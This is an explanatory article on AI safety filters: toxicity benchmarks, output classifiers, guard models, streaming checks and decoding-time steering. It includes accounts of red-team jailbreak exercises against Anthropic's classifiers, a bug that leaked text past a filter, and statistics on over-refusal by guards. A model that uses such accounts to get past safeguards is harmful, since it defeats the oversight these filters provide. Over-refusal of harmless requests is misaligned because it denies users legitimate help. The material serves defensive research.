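# Toxicity filtering after generation and context-aware decoding in language models

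## How language models produce toxic text and how it is measured

Toxicity filtering and steered decoding are two ways to make a language model's output safer without retraining the model. In filtering, a second program, usually a classifier, scores text the model has already written and then passes, blocks or replaces it. Steered decoding makes harmful continuations less likely while the model is still choosing words. Either method can use the text alone or its context, meaning the user's request, the earlier conversation and the response so far. Much of the early research used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and a benchmark from 2020 that researchers still use.

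### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate the process with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model first computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. In their example, which shrinks the vocabulary to four words, "all" gets 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

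p(word) = e^(logit of the word) / sum of e^(logit) over all words

This gives 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities. Always taking the most likely token produces generic and repetitive text, so most systems sample instead. They draw a token at random, in proportion to its probability, add it to the text and run the model again on the longer text. Before sampling, developers often make the likely tokens even likelier by dividing every logit by a number below 1, called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02, but "that" can still be drawn. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless sentence many times and then an insult. Because each token becomes part of the context for the next, one unlucky draw also changes the probabilities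 of every later token.

A safeguard can act at two points in this loop. The first is after the model computes the logits and before it draws a word. If "all" were an offensive word, subtracting 2 from its logit would cut its probability from 0.44 to about 0.10. Softmax would spread the difference over the other words, raising "the" from 0.33 to 0.53. This is the simplest form of steered decoding, and it needs access to the model's probabilities at every step. The second point is after the draw, when an output filter can check the text. The filter needs only the text, so it works even when the model's internals are inaccessible, but it cannot prevent the model from writing the text.

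### What counts as toxic

Most of the research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a scoring service run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The service's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Perspective API gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It also scores narrower attributes, such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack, but most studies keep only the toxicity score. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They call it a flawed de facto standard. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

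The definition concerns how something is said, so a polite guide to writing malware can get a low toxicity score and still do a great deal of damage. Evaluators therefore tend to test toxicity and harmful compliance separately. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, measure toxicity by having models continue offensive sentences. They measure what they call safety by counting how often models comply with a different set of prompts, such as a question about hiding a malicious payload in a harmless-looking file. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, make a similar distinction in their list of 23 benchmarks, separating tests of toxic text completion from tests of whether a model follows harmful instructions.

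Output filters today often have to catch both toxic language and dangerous instructions, along with other kinds of content. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for one commercial filter, lists "Toxic" as one category among others such as violent and sexual content. A filter's good result on toxicity is therefore weak evidence that it catches dangerous instructions, which need to be tested separately.

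To classify text by its toxicity score, someone must set a threshold, the value at which the system starts treating text as toxic. A comment that scores 0.6 is treated as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but as acceptable at 0.8. The system can then make two kinds of error, flagging harmless text or missing toxic text.

- A false positive is harmless text that the classifier marks as harmful. In Jigsaw's own early tests the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues recount.
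- A false negative is harmful text that gets through, for example a sneer about someone's religion that contains no swear word.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful text but also produces more false positives. Most of the studies discussed here use 0.5 by convention, but a developer would have good reason to set it differently for a product for schoolchildren than for a tool for moderators reading hate mail.

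Researchers also need to check whether a safeguard has made the writing worse, since a program that only repeated the word "pleasant" would score very well on toxicity. They usually measure perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. For a single token, this equals one divided by its probability, so in the example above "all" has a perplexity of about 2.3 and "that" has a perplexity of 12.5. Researchers commonly interpret a rise in perplexity as a loss of fluency, but this is only a rough guide. If an insult is the most likely way to continue a sentence, a polite continuation will have a higher perplexity even when its grammar is perfect.

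### RealToxicityPrompts

Most of the older results rely on *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that measures how often a model produces toxic text when it completes a half-typed sentence, much as autocomplete does. The researchers took sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective API, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on), about 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, on average about 12 tokens long, as the prompt. Roughly 22,000 of the prompts scored at least 0.5 and count as toxic; the other 77,000 count as non-toxic.

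For each prompt the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. Perspective API scores the continuations without the prompt, and two metrics sum up the result:

- *Expected maximum toxicity* takes the worst score among the 25 continuations of a prompt and averages it over all prompts. It describes how bad the worst case tends to be.
- *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

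Without safeguards, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on toxic ones. Its expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones. Later work uses these four numbers as the baseline for evaluating safeguards on GPT-2. The largest GPT-3 model has more than a thousand times as many parameters, but its toxicity probabilities were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.87.

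GPT-2's score of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts is the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, so the rate per continuation can be much lower. A prompt with a 1% chance of a toxic continuation on each try has a 22% chance (1 − 0.99^25) of producing at least one in 25 tries. At 5% per try, the chance is 72%. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a rate of about 2.6% per continuation would be enough to produce 0.48. For toxic prompts, under the same assumption, 8% would produce 0.88.

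Prompts do not all carry the same risk, so the true averages must be higher than these. A later experiment shows how uneven the risk can be. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran the first 1,000 prompts of the benchmark 100 times each through two newer models that had not been trained as assistants, using a different toxicity classifier. For the smaller model, OLMo 2 with one billion parameters, 0.6% of outputs were toxic. Most prompts never led to a toxic output, but one unfinished sentence, which breaks off just before saying what Hillary "might just be", did so in 19 of 100 runs on each model. Gehman and colleagues had similarly noticed that the innocuous prompts that led every model to produce toxic text often contained an opening quotation mark or broke off in a phrase like "full of".

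The other reason is how the team chose its sentences. Half of the full sentences scored as toxic, but only about a fifth of the prompts did, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are the clean first halves of toxic sentences. The team chose this mix deliberately, because a random sample of online text would contain little toxicity. As a result, the benchmark is a good stress test but doesn't reliably estimate what an ordinary user would see.

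Even without a prompt, GPT-2 had a 0.33 chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25. Gehman and colleagues traced this to the training data. In the web text GPT-2 learned from, 4.3% of documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, and at least 40,000 documents were pages that users had shared on a Reddit forum that Reddit later quarantined. A model that learns to predict such text will give abusive words some probability, so sampling will eventually pick them.

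### Instruction-tuned models

GPT-2 and the 2020 version of GPT-3 were trained only to predict the next token. Developers of current chat models add two more training stages, which Jurafsky and Martin describe. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people mark which of two responses is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both stages change the model's logits, so abusive continuations become less probable even before any outside safeguard is applied.

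The effect is clearest in tests of the same model before and after the extra training. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, ran such tests with prompts from a descendant of the 2020 benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the toxicity figure fell from 20.33% to 2.58% on non-toxic prompts and from 98.75% to 62.79% on toxic ones. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 21.67% to 4.67% and from 99.50% to 79.26%. The paper describes these percentages as average scores, but several exceed the maximum scores it reports for the same model, which is impossible for an average, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the levels. The extra training seems to help a great deal when the prompt is harmless and much less when the prompt is itself abusive.

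Kini and colleagues gave 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to open models of up to 14 billion parameters, asked for a continuation, and recorded the share of single responses that scored 0.5 or more. They used three kinds of standing instruction: a neutral one, one that forbids toxic content, and one that encourages it. They also tested "reasoning" versions of the same models, which developers have trained further to work through a problem in steps before answering, and scored only the final answer.

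| Model | Neutral | Toxicity forbidden | Toxicity encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.19% | 0.99% | 3.79% |
| Reasoning version (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) | 12.55% | 6.54% | 54.16% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.00% | 1.00% | 19.33% |
| Reasoning version (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 33.33% | 12.10% | 28.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.34% | 21.48% | 63.94% |
| Reasoning version (s1.1-7B) | 40.28% | 38.73% | 51.38% |
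| Reasoning version (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) | 7.73% | 4.47% | 49.20% |

Under a neutral instruction, one instruction-tuned model produces toxic text in about one response in thirty, and another of similar size does so in more than one in four. The label "instruction-tuned" is therefore a poor guide to how much toxic text a safeguard still has to catch. Reasoning training raised the rate in most of the pairs that Kini and colleagues compared, but the last row shows a large fall. Their study does not include the largest commercial models.

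Llama's 3.19% and GPT-2's 0.88 are not directly comparable, because Kini and colleagues counted individual toxic responses, while Gehman and colleagues counted prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. A rate of 3.19% per response could be as much as 56% on the older measure. The newer responses are also longer, since the test asked for about 150 words where the old one allowed 20 tokens. Perspective API's scoring has changed too. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of the benchmark's prompts rated toxic fell by almost half when they were rescored with a later version.

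Measured toxicity depends at least as much on the prompts as on the model. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with prompts from ToxiGen, which focuses on implicit hate speech, and found that between 34% and 40% of responses were toxic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had the lowest rate in the table above, had the highest here, at 39.5%. The task also affects the rate. Gugg and colleagues gave five older chat models toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and asked for summaries instead of the continuations used in the original test. All five produced toxic outputs more often, although Llama 2's increase was within the margin of error. A faithful summary of an abusive passage is likely to repeat some of the abuse, and a classifier that scores only the output cannot distinguish this from abuse the model added.

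## The case for checking the response

Supporters of output filters argue that a safeguard should check the text a user will receive. Checking the request instead means predicting how the model will answer, and a wrong prediction can block a harmless answer or let a toxic one through.

Some harmful responses follow requests that look acceptable. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about a pesticide's toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs later. It also mentions role-plays that drift, and products in which the model processes web pages or documents that may contain hidden instructions. In such cases, a filter on the user's message may detect nothing harmful.

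The opposite mistake is to block an alarming question that the model would have answered safely. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that this is the root cause of over-refusal, the blocking or refusing of requests that could have been answered harmlessly. Chat models already turn down many harmful requests, or respond with warnings and legal advice, and a filter on the request blocks these safe responses along with the harmful ones. To test the idea, they built a classifier called OutGuard for two open models that accept images as well as text, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5. They sorted responses into ordinary answers, refusals, admonishments and harmful answers, and trained OutGuard to flag only the harmful ones. On the main test set, OutGuard wrongly blocked 7.5% of the safe cases and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones with LLaVA. With Qwen, it wrongly blocked 6.3% and missed 1.2%.

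Li and Zhan's most informative result came from retraining LoD, a rival classifier that judges the request. LoD had wrongly blocked 62.5% of the safe cases with LLaVA and 63.9% with Qwen. After they retrained it on OutGuard's examples, with labels that described the response, those rates fell to 11.2% and 13.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing what the classifier had to predict, and OutGuard's own design added less. With LLaVA, however, retraining also raised the share of harmful responses that LoD missed from 0.3% to 9.5%.

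The gain also shrinks on harder material. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, OutGuard still blocked 58% of the questions with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen. OutGuard also needs access to the model's internal states during generation, which a plain text filter does not.

In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a text-only comparison of the same small classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, on the request alone and on the request and response together. With GPT-4o as the protected model, adding the response cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 55.7% to 30.3% and over-refusal from 26.2% to 17.1%. With DeepSeek-R1, successful attacks fell from 60.7% to 16.3% and over-refusal from 22.1% to 15.7%. A second classifier, YuFeng-XGuard, improved less, and its over-refusal on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 10.6% to 12.9%. Adding the response usually helps, but how much depends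 on the classifier.

Text filters also have practical advantages. They work with any model, and developers can update them without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes adapting filters to a new set of forbidden topics by rewriting a list of rules and training new classifiers. The researchers had also tried training a model to resist attacks that had already succeeded, but what it learned did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. Retraining a small filter can be quick. Lenin and colleagues' corrective round of training took 62 minutes on two GPUs, though preparing the data was a much larger job.

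### Blocklists and resampling

The simplest safeguard is a list of forbidden words. Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on a public list of profanity, slurs and swearwords to zero while GPT-2 generated text. This is technically a crude form of steered decoding, since it acts before each token is sampled. It still gives a fair idea of what a word list can do, because the resulting text should contain no listed words.

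Blocking a list of words did very little to reduce toxicity. The toxicity probability fell from 0.48 to 0.43 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.81 on toxic ones. Most of the toxicity that Perspective API detected evidently did not depend on the listed words. Removing a swear word from a hostile sentence leaves the sentence hostile, and the model can continue with a milder insult.

Word lists also catch harmless text. "Crack" can refer to a pastry, "shoot" to photography, and "kill" to turning off the lights. Lenin and colleagues found that their own classifier, a language model trained on hundreds of thousands of responses, still reacted to single words in this way until they added training examples aimed at these mistakes.

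A better filter scores the whole text and, if the score is too high, has the model write another draft. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on web text. For each continuation, the model wrote up to four drafts, and the system returned the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring draft if none did. The classifier was a version of BERT, an older language model often used for sorting text, that the team had trained on online comments rated by people for toxicity. They kept Perspective API out of the filter because they needed it for the evaluation, and a filter tested with its own classifier would look better than it is.

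| Prompts | Toxicity probability without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Non-toxic | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Toxic | 0.87 | 0.31 |

This is a far larger improvement than the blocklist achieved, although the two teams used different models. The filter was much less successful on toxic prompts because resampling achieves little when the model rarely generates an acceptable draft. If each draft for a given prompt is toxic with probability q, the drafts are independent, and the classifier makes no mistakes, then the system returns toxic text only when all four drafts are toxic. The probability of this is q^4, which is 6% at q = 0.5 and 81% at q = 0.95.

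Here q refers to a single draft, so the benchmark figures of 0.44 and 0.87 cannot be used as its value. The rate estimated earlier for GPT-2 was about 8% per draft. If every toxic prompt carried that same risk, using four drafts and a perfect classifier would lower the benchmark figure to about 0.001. The actual figure was 0.31, so either some prompts carry a far higher risk than others, or the BERT classifier passed text that Perspective API rates as toxic.

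Both are likely. A prompt with q = 0.5 would still count as toxic about 80% of the time after filtering, because the benchmark gives the system 25 chances to fail. Extra drafts don't help when the classifier fails to recognise toxic text. If it gives a certain kind of insult a low score, the first draft that contains that insult passes the filter.

Resampling also takes time and computing power. With a perfect classifier, the average number of drafts is 1 + q + q² + q³, or 1.9 at q = 0.5 and 3.7 at q = 0.95, so the prompts that benefit least need the most drafts. A threshold as strict as 0.01 probably rejects some harmless drafts too, which raises the average further. The extra time hardly matters for a 20-token continuation, but a user waiting for a long answer would notice it.

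### Guard models

The BERT classifier learned one notion of toxicity from one collection of comments. A guard model is a more flexible alternative, a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The policy can cover weapons, self-harm or fraud as well as abuse. Meta's Llama Guard established the approach in 2023 by giving a language model a list of risk categories and having it write a verdict. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a later family of guard models. Some recent guards, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, accept the policy as input, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model.

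Researchers usually compare guards by their F1 score. This combines precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful responses that the guard flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As a percentage, the F1 score runs from 0 to 100, and a guard needs both high precision and high recall to score well. Lenin and colleagues collected results on six English response benchmarks, and the table shows the averages.

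| Guard model | Parameters | Average F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 68.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 70.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | 80.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | 81.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 81.3 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 81.4 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 82.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | 83.6 |
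| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 83.6 |

HaloGuard 2.0 is the team's own product, and the comparison favours it. The team chose its thresholds on these same benchmarks, although choosing them on one half and testing on the other lowered the average only to 83.3. More importantly, the team designed HaloGuard's corrective training data around its errors on the benchmarks, but removed the benchmark items and near-duplicates from that data.

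Size matters less than expected, since the largest guard in the table has the lowest score. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports the same pattern. Its 0.3-billion-parameter guard averaged 82.7 on responses, compared with 84.1 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, and had up to 16.6 times less delay than guards built on large language models. A small, fast guard can therefore be nearly as accurate as a much larger one, which matters because the check has to run on every response.

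The Llama Guard models score low mainly because they miss harmful text. *RealGuard* (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 caught only 52.5% of harmful responses across five benchmarks. But the models rarely flag harmless text. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and 4 were right on 94.8% and 93.2% of a test for over-refusal, and Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did worse. An operator choosing between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard is partly choosing whether to accept more missed harm or more false alarms, and a single F1 score doesn't separate the two.

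Small differences between the leading guards probably mean little. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors of an intermediate version of their guard and judged only two-thirds to be genuine. In 19% of cases they thought the benchmark's label was wrong, and in 18% the benchmark and the guard followed different policies (some cases had two causes). Policy differences may also explain part of Llama Guard 3's low average. It scored 89.8 on one benchmark and 45.2 on another, a wider spread than one would expect from a guard that was weak overall.

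These benchmarks mostly test for broadly harmful content, and a toxicity score is a poor substitute for a guard on such material. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues tested Perspective API on about 2,900 responses. It detected only 60% of the harmful ones, even though it was one of the three classifiers whose majority vote had supplied labels for the dataset.

### Stopping a response midway

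Chat products usually display text while the model is still generating the response. If a filter needs the complete response, the operator must either withhold the text until the check finishes or show it and withdraw it afterwards, when the user may already have read it. A streaming check avoids this choice by scoring the response as it grows and stopping generation if the score gets too high.

The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Sharma and colleagues built to keep Anthropic's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The name comes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not write about. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. The team used a language model without safety training to write example requests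 and responses for every category, then varied them by translating, paraphrasing and adding known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They used these examples to train one classifier for requests and another for responses.

The response classifier produces a score after every token. The score estimates the probability that the *complete* response will be harmful, given only the part written so far. Let y be 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it is not, let T be its length in tokens, and let p(t) be the score after the first t tokens. Training minimises

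loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over t = 1 to T of BCE(y, p(t))

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln p(t) for a harmful response and −ln(1 − p(t)) for a harmless one, so the loss grows as the score moves away from the correct label. The next-token loss, the ordinary objective for training language models, keeps the classifier from drifting too far from what it had already learned, and λ sets the weight of this second loss.

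In training, every opening of a response gets the label of the whole response, even if the opening itself is harmless. Suppose many training responses begin "First, you will need" and 30% of them turn out to be harmful. If the classifier gives that opening a probability p of harm, its average loss there is −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.3. The classifier therefore learns to estimate how likely the whole response is to be harmful, which should let it stop some responses before the harmful part appears.

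Stopping a response is irreversible, so the classifier's training has to account for it. For example, if the scores after four successive tokens are 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.30, and the system stops at 0.60, the user never gets the fourth token, even though the score falls to 0.30 there. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on the highest score so far (the cumulative maximum), which in this example runs 0.05, 0.20, 0.70, 0.70. If the response was harmless, the loss counts the mistaken 0.70 again at every later position, which pushes the classifier to give a high score only when it has strong evidence.

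On its own the cumulative maximum made training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. The team solved this by mixing the two kinds of score:

p = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

ω started at 0 and rose steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The stopping thresholds were chosen by trying many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most attacks while holding false positives on harmless requests below fixed limits, such as 0.5 percentage points on ordinary multi-turn conversations.

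The team tested two versions, whose results are easy to confuse. The first was a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which makes it unusable as a product.

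The second version used improved classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7% more computing power. The human attackers never targeted this version, so the most convincing evidence of robustness comes from a different system than the low figures for added refusals and computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each response together with its request and refuses only 0.05% of production traffic.

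Checking responses accounts for very little of the 23.7% increase in compute. In the sample that Sharma and colleagues used for their estimate, an average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. Both classifiers were versions of the same small model, and the response classifier processed only the output, so it accounts for about 3% of the extra compute, or less than one percentage point. The request classifier may also have provided most of the protection. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, it cut the success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the response classifier lowered this to 0.5%. These figures support using an output filter as a second layer that adds little compute, but they do not show that it could replace the request classifier.

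A streaming check can also flag a harmful response too late. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues cut responses off where the classifier would have stopped them and had a language model judge whether the text up to that point was already harmful. The model judged it harmful in 1.17% of attack attempts.

The prototype had a more basic problem in the software around the classifier, which mistakenly let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a response. That is roughly a paragraph, easily enough for the key step of a recipe. Because of this mistake, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, although the classifier had worked correctly. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the mistake.

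### Judging unfinished text

A streaming check has to judge a response before it is complete. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. A check that stops the text there will interrupt chemistry lessons, but one that waits until it is certain may let the procedure through. The table of guard models gives a rough idea of how much worse streaming checks perform. At 4 billion parameters, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored 81.0 and the version that judges complete responses scored 83.6.

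The loss can be much greater if developers apply a classifier trained on complete responses to partial text. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, to classify complete responses. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 on harmful and on harmless responses, was 92.8, but fell to 78.6 when they ran it on responses as they grew. It still caught 98% of the harmful responses, but only 68% of the responses it flagged were harmful. On their dataset, flagging every response to a harmful prompt, whatever the response said, would do about equally well, with 99% recall and 68% precision. The classifier may therefore have been reacting mainly to the topic.

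Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from partial text directly. The team first had a language model mark the harmful sentences in each response. They then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and everything else as harmless. During training, one part of the monitor scores each token and another scores the complete response. A third term in the loss keeps the two consistent:

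−ln(1 − h × (1 − m))

Here h is the score for the complete response and m is the highest score of any token. If h is 0.9 and m is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66, but if m is also 0.9, it falls to 0.09. This trains the monitor to find at least one harmful token in any harmful response. In use, the system omits the part that scores complete responses and stops the text once it has flagged k tokens.

The 7-billion-parameter monitor reached a macro F1 of 97.5, higher than the ordinary classifier's score even on complete text. On average, it needed only the first 18% of a harmful response. An operator can adjust k to trade false alarms against missed harmful responses. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%.

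Stopping early is a good sign only if the guard is responding to what the model wrote. Lenin and colleagues found that their first guard was mostly ignoring it. In its training data, 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the prompt alone. They tested for this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and the guard got only 13.9% of the pairs right.

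An output filter can still end up classifying responses based on the question, and will then block safe answers to alarming questions, just as a request filter does. This is a serious problem for the main argument for output filters. Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal it, because most harmful responses in them follow harmful prompts.

Lenin and colleagues addressed this by pairing every safe response in a new training set with a harmful response to the same prompt. About half of the harmful responses began harmlessly, and their training labels changed from safe to harmful at the point where the harm began. After this second round of training, the average F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. In an earlier attempt, the safe and harmful responses had come from different language models. Accuracy on matched pairs rose to 88%, but the benchmark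 average improved by only 0.16 points. The team suspects that the guard had partly learned to tell the two models' styles apart.

The Streaming Content Monitor could have a milder form of the same weakness, since nearly 99% of the harmful responses in its dataset answer harmful prompts. It cannot be relying on the prompt alone, because about a third of the responses to harmful prompts are harmless, and it could not have reached its precision of 97% by flagging every response to a harmful prompt. But many of those harmless responses are probably refusals, which are easy to recognise from their first few words. A matched pair in which both responses begin by answering the question would be a harder test.

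FreoStream, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses two guards to check unfinished text. The first is an ordinary streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B. When it flags a token, a second version of the same model writes a short prediction of how the response will continue, reasons about the text and the prediction together, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". For example, the phrase "how to overdose" may trigger the first guard, but the second can overrule it if the text seems to be heading towards advice on prevention.

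With GPT-4o as the protected model, over-refusal fell from 28.4% with the original guard to 7.2%, and the share of successful attacks fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. With DeepSeek-R1, over-refusal fell from 19.4% to 9.4% and successful attacks from 8.6% to 6.4%. The prediction step can only cancel a block, so it cannot have caused the drop in successful attacks. Wang and colleagues removed each part in turn and confirmed that the drop came from additional training of the first guard. Without the prediction step, over-refusal with GPT-4o rose back to 28.7%, while the share of successful attacks hardly changed.

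Reaching the second verdict takes time, and the protected model keeps generating text in the meantime. Unless the product holds this text back, the user may see some of it before the block takes effect, much as the participants in Anthropic's test did after the software error. Wang and colleagues also tested only on existing benchmarks and used another language model, GPT-5, to judge both attacks and refusals.

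FreoStream and the Streaming Content Monitor have not been compared on a common test, so it is unclear which is better. Li and colleagues measured how well their monitor sorted a fixed set of responses, while Wang and colleagues measured what got through when a live model was under attack. Both sets of results indicate that a streaming check needs training or extra reasoning designed for incomplete text.

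### After the block

The main objection to relying on output filters is that they can identify an unacceptable response but do not supply a better one. Even a perfect classifier would leave the user with a refusal message or a partial answer.

Lenin and colleagues list three options for what the operator can do next: stop the text, replace the remainder with a safe completion, or let the response finish and send it to a reviewer. Review comes too late to keep the text from the user. A replacement is more helpful, but unless it is a stock phrase, a model has to write it, and the filter does not help the model write it well. Resampling has the same limit, since the model that failed the first time also writes the later drafts. In the earlier calculation, all four drafts for a prompt with q = 0.95 were toxic 81% of the time. Blocking all four would keep the toxic text from the user but leave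 them without an answer.

Whether blocking a response is a good outcome depends on the request. Someone who asks for help with a nerve agent should get nothing, so a block is right. But if a nurse asks about overdose thresholds and the model adds one dangerous sentence to otherwise useful advice, a block serves the nurse poorly because it cuts the answer off in the middle.

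## The case for steering each word

Supporters of steered decoding argue that it avoids the main drawback of blocking, because the user still gets a complete answer. Steering leads the model to a different word before it writes a harmful phrase, and the model then continues the answer.

Steering should also help most when the model strongly favors a toxic word, because resampling will often produce that word again. Suppose one word would make a reply toxic and the model picks it 80% of the time. Four independent drafts would all contain the word 41% of the time (0.8^4), leaving even a perfect filter with no nontoxic draft to choose. Lowering the word's logit by 4 relative to the alternatives would reduce its probability to about 7% in a single draft. The difficulty is working out which words to lower, and by how much, at every step.

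### Changing the hidden states

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that changes a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. GPT-2 stores some of these numbers for every earlier token and uses them to predict the next one. PPLM adjusts the stored numbers slightly before each new token, as if the earlier text had been a little different.

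A very small classifier determines the adjustment. It has a single layer with about a thousand adjustable values, and it estimates from the hidden states how likely the text is to be non-toxic. The gradient of that estimate gives the direction in which each stored number would have to move to raise it. PPLM then takes a step in that direction:

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

Here ΔH is the total change to the stored numbers, g is the gradient of the logarithm of the classifier's estimate, and α sets the step size. ΔH starts at zero. Dividing g by its length ‖g‖ raised to the power γ keeps very steep gradients from causing huge steps. For each token, PPLM repeats this update 3 to 10 times, then recomputes the logits from the changed numbers and samples the token. Every repetition requires a forward and a backward pass through the language model, which makes the method very slow.

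Without restraint, these steps soon produce text that satisfies the classifier but makes little sense. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving the next-word probabilities far from those of the unmodified model. They also blended the two sets of probabilities before sampling:

p(word) ∝ (steered probability)^s × (original probability)^(1 − s)

They found that values of s between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. At s = 0.9, a word whose probability steering had cut from 50% to 5% would rise to about 6% before rescaling, so the blend only slightly weakens the steering.

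The team tested PPLM on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. On adversarial triggers, strings of text that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist output, PPLM cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6%. On one-word prompts, the toxic share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". That rise may well be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the method works on ordinary prompts.

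Dathathri and colleagues argued that changing hidden states is more effective than adjusting the output probabilities directly. They based this on a different task, steering text towards a topic with a list of words. Human raters judged 47.8% of the texts from their method, PPLM, to be on topic, compared with 35.7% for a method that only made the listed words more likely. PPLM also raised the probability of related words that were not on the list. But it had an advantage in this comparison because it generated several drafts and kept the best one.

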